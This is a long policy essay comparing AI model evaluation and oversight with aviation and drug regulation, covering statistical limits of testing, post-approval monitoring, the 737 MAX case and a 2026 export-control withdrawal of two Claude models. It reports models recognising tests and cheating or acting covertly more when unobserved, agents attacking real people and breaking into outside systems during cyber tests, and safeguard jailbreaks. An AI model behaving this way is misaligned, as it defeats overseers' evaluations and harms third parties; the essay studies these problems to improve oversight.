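Suppose a product fails in a fraction p of its uses. The chance that it passes one test is 1 − p, and the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually define the highest plausible failure rate after a clean record as the rate at which such a record would occur only 5 percent of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 100 clean tests, the failure rate could still be 3 percent, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

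If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. This result, called the rule of three, holds only if the testers notice every failure and the tests resemble real use.

The FAA wants any given catastrophic failure to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. A rate this low is reasonable for a large fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure over 30 years.

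If none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial develops a particular harm, its true rate could still be one in 1,000, which would mean about 1,000 cases if a million people took the drug. Harms that are also common illnesses are harder to rule out, because a heart attack in the drug group may not have been caused by the drug.

An AI model that completes a million test runs without a failure could still fail up to three times per million uses. At a billion uses a day, that is up to 3,000 failures a day. To lower that limit to one a day, the developer would need three billion clean runs, the same as the number of test hours the aircraft maker would need. This is less impractical for AI than for aircraft, because a test can be a single question and answer. At a cent each, three billion of them would cost $30 million, about as much as an inexpensive pivotal trial. But an agent's task can last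 for hours, and someone or something has to judge whether each run was clean.

According to Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who knows only that a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. Anyone who uses that test to claim the system will run for a million hours must already have had good reasons to believe it would.

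### How aviation gets to one in a billion

Airlines have used thousands of each established type of pump or sensor, so engineers know how often these physical parts fail. They can combine these rates to estimate the likelihood of failures too rare for anyone to have seen. The calculation depends on duplicate parts failing independently, which engineers can make nearly true by giving the parts separate housings and power supplies.

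Software faults are design mistakes, so a backup copy of a program has the same faults as the original. Engineers have tried to get around this by having separate teams write different versions of a program, which then vote on each output. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, gives an example in which three versions run once a second and each fails once in a million runs. The voting system fails about once in 100 million hours if the versions fail independently, but could fail as often as once in 100 hours if they tend to fail together.

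In the best-known experiment on this question, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone, so where one team makes a mistake, another often will too. No practical test could rule out such joint failures for an airliner. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

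Aviation therefore relies on how engineers write software. Under the software standard DO-178C, engineers must link every requirement to a test and to the code that implements it, and they must be able to trace every piece of code back to a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that code with no requirement behind it counts against the applicant even if it works.

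These rules make mistakes less likely, but nobody can say by how much. The standard sets no failure rate for software. Littlewood and Strigini quote a 1992 draft of an earlier edition, whose drafters looked for a way to estimate the chance of remaining software errors and found none they could trust at such low rates. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a similar passage from a later standard. The well-known one-in-a-billion target thus excludes software faults, so aviation's evidence is weaker than people might assume from that figure.

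A development method's good record is only weak evidence that its next program will be reliable enough. If all ten programs produced with the method have been reliable enough, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next one will be is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92 percent. Designers can improve reliability more by changing little at a time, keeping critical functions simple and separating them from everything else. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler recommend limiting the number of interacting parts so that engineers can still analyse them. But disciplined programming cannot correct a bad requirement. MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when its sensor reported a high angle, as Boeing had designed it to do.

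### How medicine finds harms rarer than its trials

A regulator that knows how a harm develops can look for its early stages. For example, drugs often injure the liver, and doctors have long been able to measure the damage. By a rule of thumb called Hy's law, about one in ten patients who develop jaundice from drug-induced liver damage will die or need a transplant. If nobody dies in a trial of 3,000 patients but two develop this kind of jaundice, reviewers can still estimate that roughly one in 15,000 people who take the drug will die or need a transplant.

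Carpenter and Ezell argue that the list of things that could go wrong with a drug is manageable in practice, even if it is endless in theory. Specialists know of particular dangers, such as heart damage from cancer drugs, and a trial can define these outcomes in advance. Trials are weakest at detecting harms that nobody thought to check for.

Regulators can also accept a higher failure rate in medicine than in aviation. The FDA weighs a drug's harms against its benefits, and a risk of one in 1,000 may be worth taking for someone with a fatal cancer. The harm is also mostly limited to people who take the drug, so doctors can stop prescribing it before most potential patients are exposed. A product whose failure could affect millions of people at once would need much stronger evidence before release.

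### What AI developers have instead

AI developers have no parts with known failure rates, and they are still working out which harms to look for. Engineers also cannot trace a language model's code to requirements, because its behaviour comes from training. Zietsman, who is promoting a framework for the written instructions given to AI systems, quotes a European aviation study that calls the link between requirements and implementation in machine learning "statistical rather than deterministic". The aviation standard being prepared for such systems uses statistical limits on performance, so the evidence depends more on testing.

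Developers instead combine several weaker kinds of evidence. Evaluations for dangerous abilities are perhaps the most useful, because if a model cannot help someone make a weapon, it does not matter how often it would try. This reasoning no longer holds once a model acquires the ability, as OpenAI's Astra did in cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute tests for skills in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for autonomous behaviour, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

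Realistic tests of dangerous capabilities can themselves cause harm. The AI Security Institute gave AI agents internet access in a cybersecurity test because a real attacker would have it, and some agents then took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest tests of this kind, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), and by October it could resume most of its work with tighter controls. Those controls are sensible, but they make the tests less like real attacks.

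An alignment assessment examines how a model tends to behave. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic examined flattery of users, the ability to commit sabotage and several other traits. The conclusions of such assessments can depend on comparisons with older models. In July 2026, Anthropic supported its case for Claude Opus 5 by noting that the model showed no new worrying traits and was no more capable overall than Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had rated very low. Aircraft makers reason similarly when they modify a trusted design. If the assessment of the older model is wrong, the error carries over to the newer one. Incidents during cybersecurity tests later made Anthropic less certain of its risk ratings, so it raised the rating for its September models.

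In adversarial testing, people or other AI models try to make a system misbehave. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried. The time they needed to find a general method rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. That is progress, but an attacker who has found a working method can use it every time. The rule of three does not apply here, because it assumes that users do not search for inputs that make a product fail.

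Interpretability research examines the activity inside a model. Anthropic used it on Claude Mythos 5 and found that when the model took reckless or destructive actions for a user, it represented them internally as transgressive. Someone who saw only the actions might have attributed them to a misunderstanding. But researchers can identify only some of what happens inside a large model, so finding no sign of deception is weak evidence that there is none.

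A safety case brings such evidence together in a structured argument. A developer might argue that a model will not help a novice make a biological weapon because the model lacks some of the necessary knowledge, filters block most requests for the rest, and staff will notice repeated attempts. Each step needs its own evidence and assumptions, so a reviewer can see which step the conclusion depends on most. But the format adds no evidence. If every step depends on tests that the model can recognise as tests, all the steps may fail at once.

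### Models that recognise tests

Several studies show that models can tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study that gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from tests and real conversations. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In *EvalDetectBench*'s own study of 12 models, the figure ranged from 76 to 89 percent, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within months.

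Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results do not show how often a model considers unprompted whether it is being tested. Anthropic's interpretability work gives some idea of this. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs that the model thought it was being tested in about 26 percent of the problems in a coding benchmark and 16 percent of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1 percent of real conversations. Models do not always say when they think they are being tested. Claude Opus 4.7 said it might be in a test in roughly 9 percent of transcripts from one alignment evaluation.

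Some test results have already been unusable because models recognized the tests. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withheld the full results of three extreme scenarios because so many of the model's responses described them as tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment in 2026 for the same reason.

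It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what models do. In a small experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave two Claude models a chance to cheat on a task, with or without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, compared episodes in which a model's written reasoning showed suspicion of a test with episodes in which it did not.

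| Model | Behaviour | No mention or sign of a test | Told of a test, or suspecting one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Cheating | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Cheating | 34% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Unsafe robot control | 39% | 24% |

The Claude experiment took a couple of days, and its author calls it tentative. The robot figures show only a correlation, since the episodes that made the model suspicious may have differed in other ways. Experiments that alter a model's awareness of being tested give firmer evidence. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI evaluation group, in which models took more covert actions when researchers suppressed their reasoning about being tested, and fewer when researchers inserted such reasoning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) mentions a similar result from Anthropic,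 in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more in some scenarios when its awareness of being tested was suppressed.

Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations at OpenAI, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose shifted the results substantially one way, and telling it a wrong purpose shifted them substantially the other way. A model may also behave recklessly because it thinks nothing in a simulation matters. The evidence that models recognise tests is strong, but the effect on their behaviour seems to depend on the model and the test, so a regulator would not know whether to adjust a good score up or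 down.

### Why a million tests may count as a thousand

Any forecast from tests depends on the tests being a fair sample of real use. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 10,000 real uses but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises all but 1,000 of a million tests. The developer will see no failures about 90 percent of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). The rule of three would then put the failure rate below three per million. The true rate is 100 per million, which means 100,000 failures a day at a billion uses a day. Only the 1,000 unrecognised tests are evidence of how the model behaves in real use, and 1,000 tests without a failure can rule out only rates above three in 1,000.

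Running more tests that a model can recognise as tests does not show whether it behaves differently in real use. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average score cannot reveal this difference, because two models can have the same average while one behaves identically everywhere and the other changes completely between tests and real use. Testers have to measure the two conditions separately. Bad results remain more informative than good ones, since a model that helps make a weapon in a test has shown that it can. Tests give much weaker support to a claim that a model rarely does something, because it may do that thing more often in real use.

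A wing bends under a load and a drug acts on the liver in the same way whether or not anyone is running a test, whereas an AI model may behave differently when tested. People also react to tests, as when a pilot in a simulator expects something to go wrong. Drug trials reduce this problem through blinding, and the equivalent for AI would be to hide the test from the model.

Developers could make a model less likely to recognize a test by building tests from real conversations and tasks, or by suppressing the internal signals that go with recognition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Outside testers can use this method only if the developer gives them access to the model's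 internals. Hsu and Arnesen compare tests with real use, which OpenAI has begun to do routinely. That comparison requires a model already in use, so it can't inform the first decision to release the model.

### The cars that recognised a test

The nearest precedent comes from the car industry. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran cleanly in the laboratory, but on the road some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. American carmakers and importers ran most of the certification tests themselves, but the software would have recognised the agency's own laboratory tests too.

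Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. The European Union later added a road test to its approval process. The case supports testing AI models in conditions close to real use. However, an exhaust meter gives a reading on every journey, while a dangerous action by an AI model may be rare and hard to recognise.

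Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to cheat emissions tests, and the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017. An AI model could learn to behave better in tests without anyone intending it, because training rewarded good behaviour in situations that looked like tests. The threat of prosecution would then do less to prevent the problem, and investigators would have no short piece of code to find. A law against deliberately gaming tests would still be useful, but developers would also need a duty to check whether their models had learned to do so by accident.

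### Harms without an agreed probability

The rule of three can at least put an upper limit on the rate of a failure that testers know how to count. Some of the most serious harms feared from AI, such as losing control of a system, have never happened. Carpenter and Ezell draw on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risks with known probabilities and events that people can list but cannot assign probabilities to. They add that some harms from AI may be hard even to imagine in advance. Banks ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis but did not test for a large enough fall in house prices. Adversarial testers are similarly limited to the attacks they can think of.

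The words that developers use for such risks are therefore hard to check. The FAA sets a maximum rate for failures it calls catastrophic. When Anthropic changed its estimate from "very low" to "low", readers could see that it had risen, but they had no accident record against which to judge either term.

One reply is that aviation and medicine did not begin with good measures either. According to Carpenter and Ezell, the FDA's standards developed alongside pharmacology and experimental methods, and cancer researchers shaped its view of phased trials. Aviation regulators derived the one-in-a-billion target from earlier accident rates. An AI regulator that required tests and collected the results could also improve its measures over time.

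The reply is persuasive for harms that happen often enough to be counted, such as break-ins by AI agents. It is weaker for a catastrophe that might happen only once, because aviation and medicine learned much of what they know from accidents they could survive. Near misses could provide some of the missing evidence, though a regulator would have to guess how many near misses correspond to one disaster. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against imposing the strictest possible rule whenever someone can imagine a terrible outcome.

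A regulator can sometimes approve a system without knowing its probability of failure. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which designers could never assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety systems. About 30,000 realistic trials without a failure could support a claim that the failure rate is no higher than one in 10,000, and many AI tests could include that many trials. An AI developer could assume that its model will misbehave at that rate and add barriers that limit the damage, such as a separate system that blocks access to the internet. The barriers would help only if the model could not defeat them all in the same way.

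## Changes, incident reports and withdrawal after approval

Aviation and drug regulators monitor products after approving them because tests cannot find every failure before release. They decide when a changed product needs another review, collect reports of harm and can order a product out of use. AI developers and governments already do some form of each, mostly without settled rules.

### Amending a 1967 design

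The 737 MAX reached the market as an amendment to an aircraft that the FAA had certified in 1967. It was the 12th derivative of that design, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In a 2012 filing, Boeing listed 201 significant changes from the previous generation, 94 of them to the aircraft's systems. Boeing only briefly mentioned MCAS, the software involved in both crashes, among the changes to the flight controls.

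A company that amends an existing certificate can keep following older regulations for the parts it doesn't change. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, it can also follow them for changed parts if meeting current regulations would add little safety or be impractical. For the 737 MAX, Boeing used the impracticality exception to avoid fully meeting a newer rule on cockpit alerts, which is meant to help crews deal with several warnings at once. The crews in both fatal MAX crashes had faced multiple simultaneous warnings. In 2022 Congress let two later versions of the MAX keep the old alerting system too, on condition that Boeing add other safety features.

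Amending an old design is often sensible because pilots and mechanics already know its faults and it is cheaper than starting again. The committee cites an industry analyst who put the cost of fitting new engines to the 737 at about $3 billion, against roughly $10 billion for a new aeroplane. But a review organised around a list of changes can miss how they combine. MCAS looked like a small software change, and Boeing needed it only because of the new engines. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA evaluate every change in the context of the whole aircraft.

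### Clearance by likeness

The FDA approves most moderate-risk medical devices by comparing them with older ones. Under section 510(k) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the new device must be as safe and effective as the old one and must not raise new kinds of safety questions. Most applicants do not need a clinical trial.

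This spares companies from proving again that a slightly different thermometer works. But small differences between successive devices can add up over a long chain. If each of ten successive implants lasted 5 percent less time than the one before, a difference reviewers could easily miss, the tenth would last only about 60 percent as long as the original (0.95¹⁰).

A metal hip made by DePuy came to market through the FDA's 510(k) route. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000, because too many patients needed a second operation. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg later traced the chain of earlier devices it had been compared to back more than five decades, and found some that surgeons had abandoned for failing too often. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine advised the FDA to replace the 510(k) route, but the agency kept it.

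AI developers risk the same drift when they argue that a new model is no more worrying than the last one, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 5. They could guard against it by also testing each model against a fixed standard or a much older model.

### Agreeing on updates in advance

AI created a practical problem for the FDA's device reviewers because a company may want to retrain its software every few months. A 2022 law lets the agency approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and what risks the changes might bring.

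Suppose a company sells software that spots strokes on brain scans. In its plan, the company might commit to retraining the software on scans from new hospitals, testing each version on a fixed set of scans never used for training, and releasing only versions that catch at least 95 percent of the strokes in that set. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the company can release every update that passes. It has to go back to the agency for a change outside the plan, such as detecting tumours.

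These plans work because the software has one job and reviewers can agree on what counts as doing it well. The developer of a general-purpose model could write such a plan for changes to a model it has already assessed, but not for its next model, whose abilities it can only guess at.

| Change to an assessed model | What it might affect | Possible rule in a change plan |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter filter | Refusals of harmless requests | Release at once and report afterwards |
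| Further training for a narrow task | Existing safeguards | Repeat a fixed set of safety tests first |
| New tools or longer unsupervised work | What the model can accomplish | Repeat the dangerous-capability tests with the tools attached |
| Looser safeguards for some customers | Who can reach dangerous abilities | Get approval for the group of customers |
| New underlying model | Potentially everything | Full assessment |

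### Deciding what the product is

A drug regulator can usually identify a drug by its molecule. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that AI offers anything as stable, because companies along the distribution chain can fine-tune a model (train it further) or build it into software that gives it tools. Even slight fine-tuning can make a model less safe. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of a commercial OpenAI model's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

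The European Union uses computing power as its main measure. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Training a model further on ten examples would use far less than that.

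*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that such thresholds also miss the gains a developer can get from a trained model by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. In the paper's illustration, an ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ calculations in training might need only 10²⁴ if the model used more computation on each question, which would put it well under the European threshold.

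Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model with two sets of safeguards, so approving them depends on how a regulator defines the product. If it treated the trained model as the product, it would have to give both the same verdict, and removing a filter would not count as a change. But if it treated every combination of model, filters and tools as a separate product, it would have far too many to review.

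Aviation has a reasonable compromise, in which the FAA certifies engines separately from aircraft and the aircraft maker must then show that its design works safely with the engine installed. An AI regulator could likewise assess a model once, state limits on its use, and require further evidence from companies that build it into riskier products. Carpenter and Ezell warn that these companies often lack the expertise and inside information to test a model properly. Engine makers must supply installation instructions and operating limits, and AI developers would need to supply something similar.

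A company may not know that its product has changed. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that some businesses' software automatically adopts the latest model, so these businesses could start using a new model without deciding to.

### Accidents and near misses

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates serious crashes in the United States. It is independent of the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the manufacturer. It cannot write regulations, but it publishes its findings and recommendations, and the FAA has to reply. Under international rules, accident investigators aim to prevent future accidents, and courts or regulators deal with blame separately.

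Crews can also report mistakes that did not cause an accident. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, controllers, mechanics and others, and it removes names before sharing the reports. If people report an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally won't penalize them for it. This gives them a reason to describe errors nobody else would have discovered. In November 2018, between the two MAX crashes, an American captain used the system to complain about how little the flight manual explained.

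Drug safety depends more on counting cases. A drug company that learns of a serious and unexpected reaction must tell the FDA within 15 days, but doctors and patients report voluntarily, and most do not. A 2006 review of 37 studies found that typically about 94 percent of reactions went unreported. The FDA also cannot calculate a rate from the reports alone, because they do not include how many people took the drug. The reports are most useful for detecting rare, striking injuries. Doctors could fail to notice that a drug was causing extra heart attacks, as Vioxx did, because they expect some of their patients to have heart attacks anyway.

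The FDA therefore also asks companies to carry out further studies after approval, but companies often finish them late or not at all. Carpenter and Ezell cite an analysis of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments and submitted another 8 for review. In 2022 the health department's inspector general looked at a different group, drugs the FDA had approved early on limited evidence. Of 104 applications with unfinished confirmatory trials, 35 had at least one trial past its planned completion date. Congress responded that December by letting the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants early approval, when the agency has much more influence over the company than it does once the drug is on sale.

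AI developers now have reporting duties too.

| Event | Who must report | Deadline | Who investigates from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft accident in the United States | Airline or other operator | Immediately | National Transportation Safety Board |
| Serious, unexpected drug reaction | Drug company | 15 days | FDA, in cases it pursues |
| Critical safety incident under California's law | Frontier AI developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No dedicated body |
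| Safety incident under New York's law, from January 2027 | Large frontier AI developer | 72 hours | No dedicated body |

New York gives developers a fifth of the time California does to report an incident, but the definition of an incident probably matters more. Under California's law, a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer in ways that show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. When Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during tests in 2026, nobody was reported hurt and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, so the law may not have required a report. In aviation, an event like that would count as a near miss worth studying.

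Anthropic published an account of the configuration error, but the company was investigating itself. An independent board could have examined the error, compared the case with similar ones at OpenAI, Meta and Google, and told every developer how to prevent a repeat.

Incident data are harder to combine in AI than in medicine. Carpenter and Ezell note that the FDA can pool the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. But Anthropic followed Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 in the same year, and customers attach different tools to each. Incident reports would need to record the exact version, safeguards and tools so that investigators could tell which other systems had the same fault.

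### Fifteen more crashes

The Lion Air crash on 29 October 2018 gave the FAA a reason to ground the aircraft, the strongest power it has after approval. On 7 November it instead ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with a runaway stabiliser. FAA staff had mentioned MCAS in the draft order, but the agency removed it. Stephen Dickson, who became FAA administrator in 2019, told the House committee that the unfamiliar name might have confused pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, replied that the omission left pilots with a poor understanding of the system and that the symptoms differed from those of an ordinary runaway. Boeing described MCAS to airlines three days after the directive, by which time many had asked for information.

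On 3 December the FAA completed a risk analysis, FlightGlobal reports. The agency estimated that the flaw, if uncorrected, could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The estimate assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns* gives the rate as one crash every two or three years. If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, that would be about one crash per 36 million flight hours, nearly 30 times the rate the FAA allows for a catastrophic failure in a new design.

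The FAA's estimate of 15 crashes assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the new directive and react correctly within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). If only 90 out of 100 did, the same calculation would have given 150 crashes. The agency had little evidence for the 99% assumption. Two crews had faced the failure by then, both before the directive. One had crashed, and the other had landed safely with help from a third pilot.

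Dickson later defended the decision to let the MAX keep flying, saying the agency had believed the directive was sufficient, Aerospace America reports. Boeing was already working on new software, so the FAA was not accepting 15 crashes. But an interim measure has to be safe enough for as long as it lasts, and the FAA could not know whether the directive met that standard without better evidence about pilots. An expert panel of the National Academies of Sciences later made 13 recommendations for improving the FAA's method, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The agency declined to discuss the MAX analysis with the panel.

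The Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed on 10 March 2019. Almond recounts that China, the United Kingdom and other countries grounded the MAX before the United States did so on 13 March. In the meantime, engineers in the FAA's Seattle office had recommended grounding it because the two accidents looked alike. One made a preliminary estimate that the risk was more than 13 times what FAA guidelines allow, according to MarketBeat's *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023). An FAA official said this suggested a 25 percent chance of another accident within 60 days. That is about one crash every seven months, much more often than the December analysis predicted.

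The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA leaders had followed their usual practice of waiting for detailed data, but called the agency's processes "outdated" (CNN, 2023). AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* stresses that officials were waiting for data rather than overriding internal recommendations. The difference is small, because a manager who receives a recommendation to ground an aircraft and decides to wait has rejected it for the time being. Other regulators acted on the similarity between the crashes. The delay in March harmed nobody, but the decision in December left the aircraft flying until the second crash, which killed 157 people.

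The FAA grounded the MAX in the United States for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS so that it uses both sensors and no longer activates repeatedly. The FAA published the changes it proposed to require and took public comments before letting the aircraft fly again.

### Eighteen days without Fable

A US government order led to the withdrawal of two AI models much faster. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, a Commerce Department letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. The company had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it cut off everyone. Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of export controls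 against a particular frontier model.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs an export licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis uncertain. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet it restricted nearly all foreigners. It also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Handing over a model's weights would probably qualify, but someone who types a question into Fable receives only an answer.

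In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the legal framework plausible on its face, though he too doubts that using a model remotely is an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. A company sued over the order on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

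The letter gave no specific reason. Rozenshtein relays the explanation of David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown that users could get past Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks described the result as a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen only a narrow technique that exposed a few minor, already known flaws.

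Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that Amazon's researchers had got the model to write code exploiting one flaw. Anthropic tried the same demonstration on eight other models, including one of its own small ones, and all eight succeeded. If that is right, the withdrawal removed very little danger, because attackers could have used the other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but other developers could check it fairly easily.

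Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked who had assessed the risk, he pointed to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Strong safeguards can still have a gap, but the government has not published an assessment of how serious this one was.

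On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models and computing power for tests.

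Critics with different views on regulation objected to the process. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls this order arbitrary because officials had no agreed threshold or formal test. The libertarian Cato Institute opposes FDA-style approval for AI, but considers the FDA's process better than this one because the FDA must decide on technical grounds. Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the order came before the classified testing set up by that month's executive order could have begun. According to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the government reportedly completed its testing framework in August but did not publish it.

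The FAA's delay offers a defence of the order. The agency had a formal risk estimate and clear legal authority, and it still waited until a second crash. If Fable's flaw had been as grave as Sacks said, waiting for complete evidence could have meant acting too late. An emergency power can reasonably let officials act first if they soon give written reasons and let the company contest them. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law with a fair and transparent process.

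### Weights that nobody can recall

Anthropic could obey the order within hours because Fable runs on computers that Anthropic controls or rents. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, which anyone can download and run privately. If the developer later discovers a danger, it can stop offering the weights but cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded.

Model weights are harder to withdraw than aircraft or drugs because copies do not run out and each can be copied again. A grounded airliner is easy to track because it is large, has a serial number and needs an airport. Pharmacies return recalled pills, and any that remain are eventually used up or expire. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* makes a similar point about export controls, which rely on physical goods that officials can track. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers,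 and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies kept circulating. The same could happen if someone stole weights that a developer never meant to publish.

Governments would still have some influence. Hosting sites could remove a dangerous model and cloud companies could refuse to run it, which would stop many casual users. Ansari examined 20 ways of controlling models in use and judged none adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's built-in safeguards, though controls on the platform around it may remain in place.

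A developer that publishes weights should therefore assume that it cannot correct a mistake later. It should test the model with the safeguards trained away, as a hostile user would modify it. OpenAI did something like this in 2025 before publishing its gpt-oss models, when it fine-tuned one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Such a test can cover only current methods and tools, and the weights will still be available when better methods and tools exist.

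The need for caution is greater because an AI model can harm people who never used it. Most drug injuries happen to the patient who took the drug, though overuse of antibiotics also breeds resistant bacteria that infect others. A criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital's computers harms patients who had no say in deciding whether the model was safe enough.

This also weakens incident reporting. A doctor who suspects a drug can ask what the patient took, but a hospital under attack may not know that a model was involved, let alone which one. The developer may be the only one who can link the attack to its model. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep Fable data for 30 days, partly to find and study attempts to get past the safeguards. When someone runs downloaded weights on a private machine, the developer has no such records.

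## What a government veto over AI releases would do

Once a developer has published a dangerous model's weights, no regulator can get them back. Partly for that reason, many proposals would let the government refuse a release beforehand. A veto would also affect models the regulator never saw, because developers would decide what to build and how to test it with the regulator's decision in mind. Economists have studied how drug companies respond to such a veto, and their reasoning suggests that one copied from the FDA would deter AI developers much less than it deters drug companies.

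### When a bad product is worth testing

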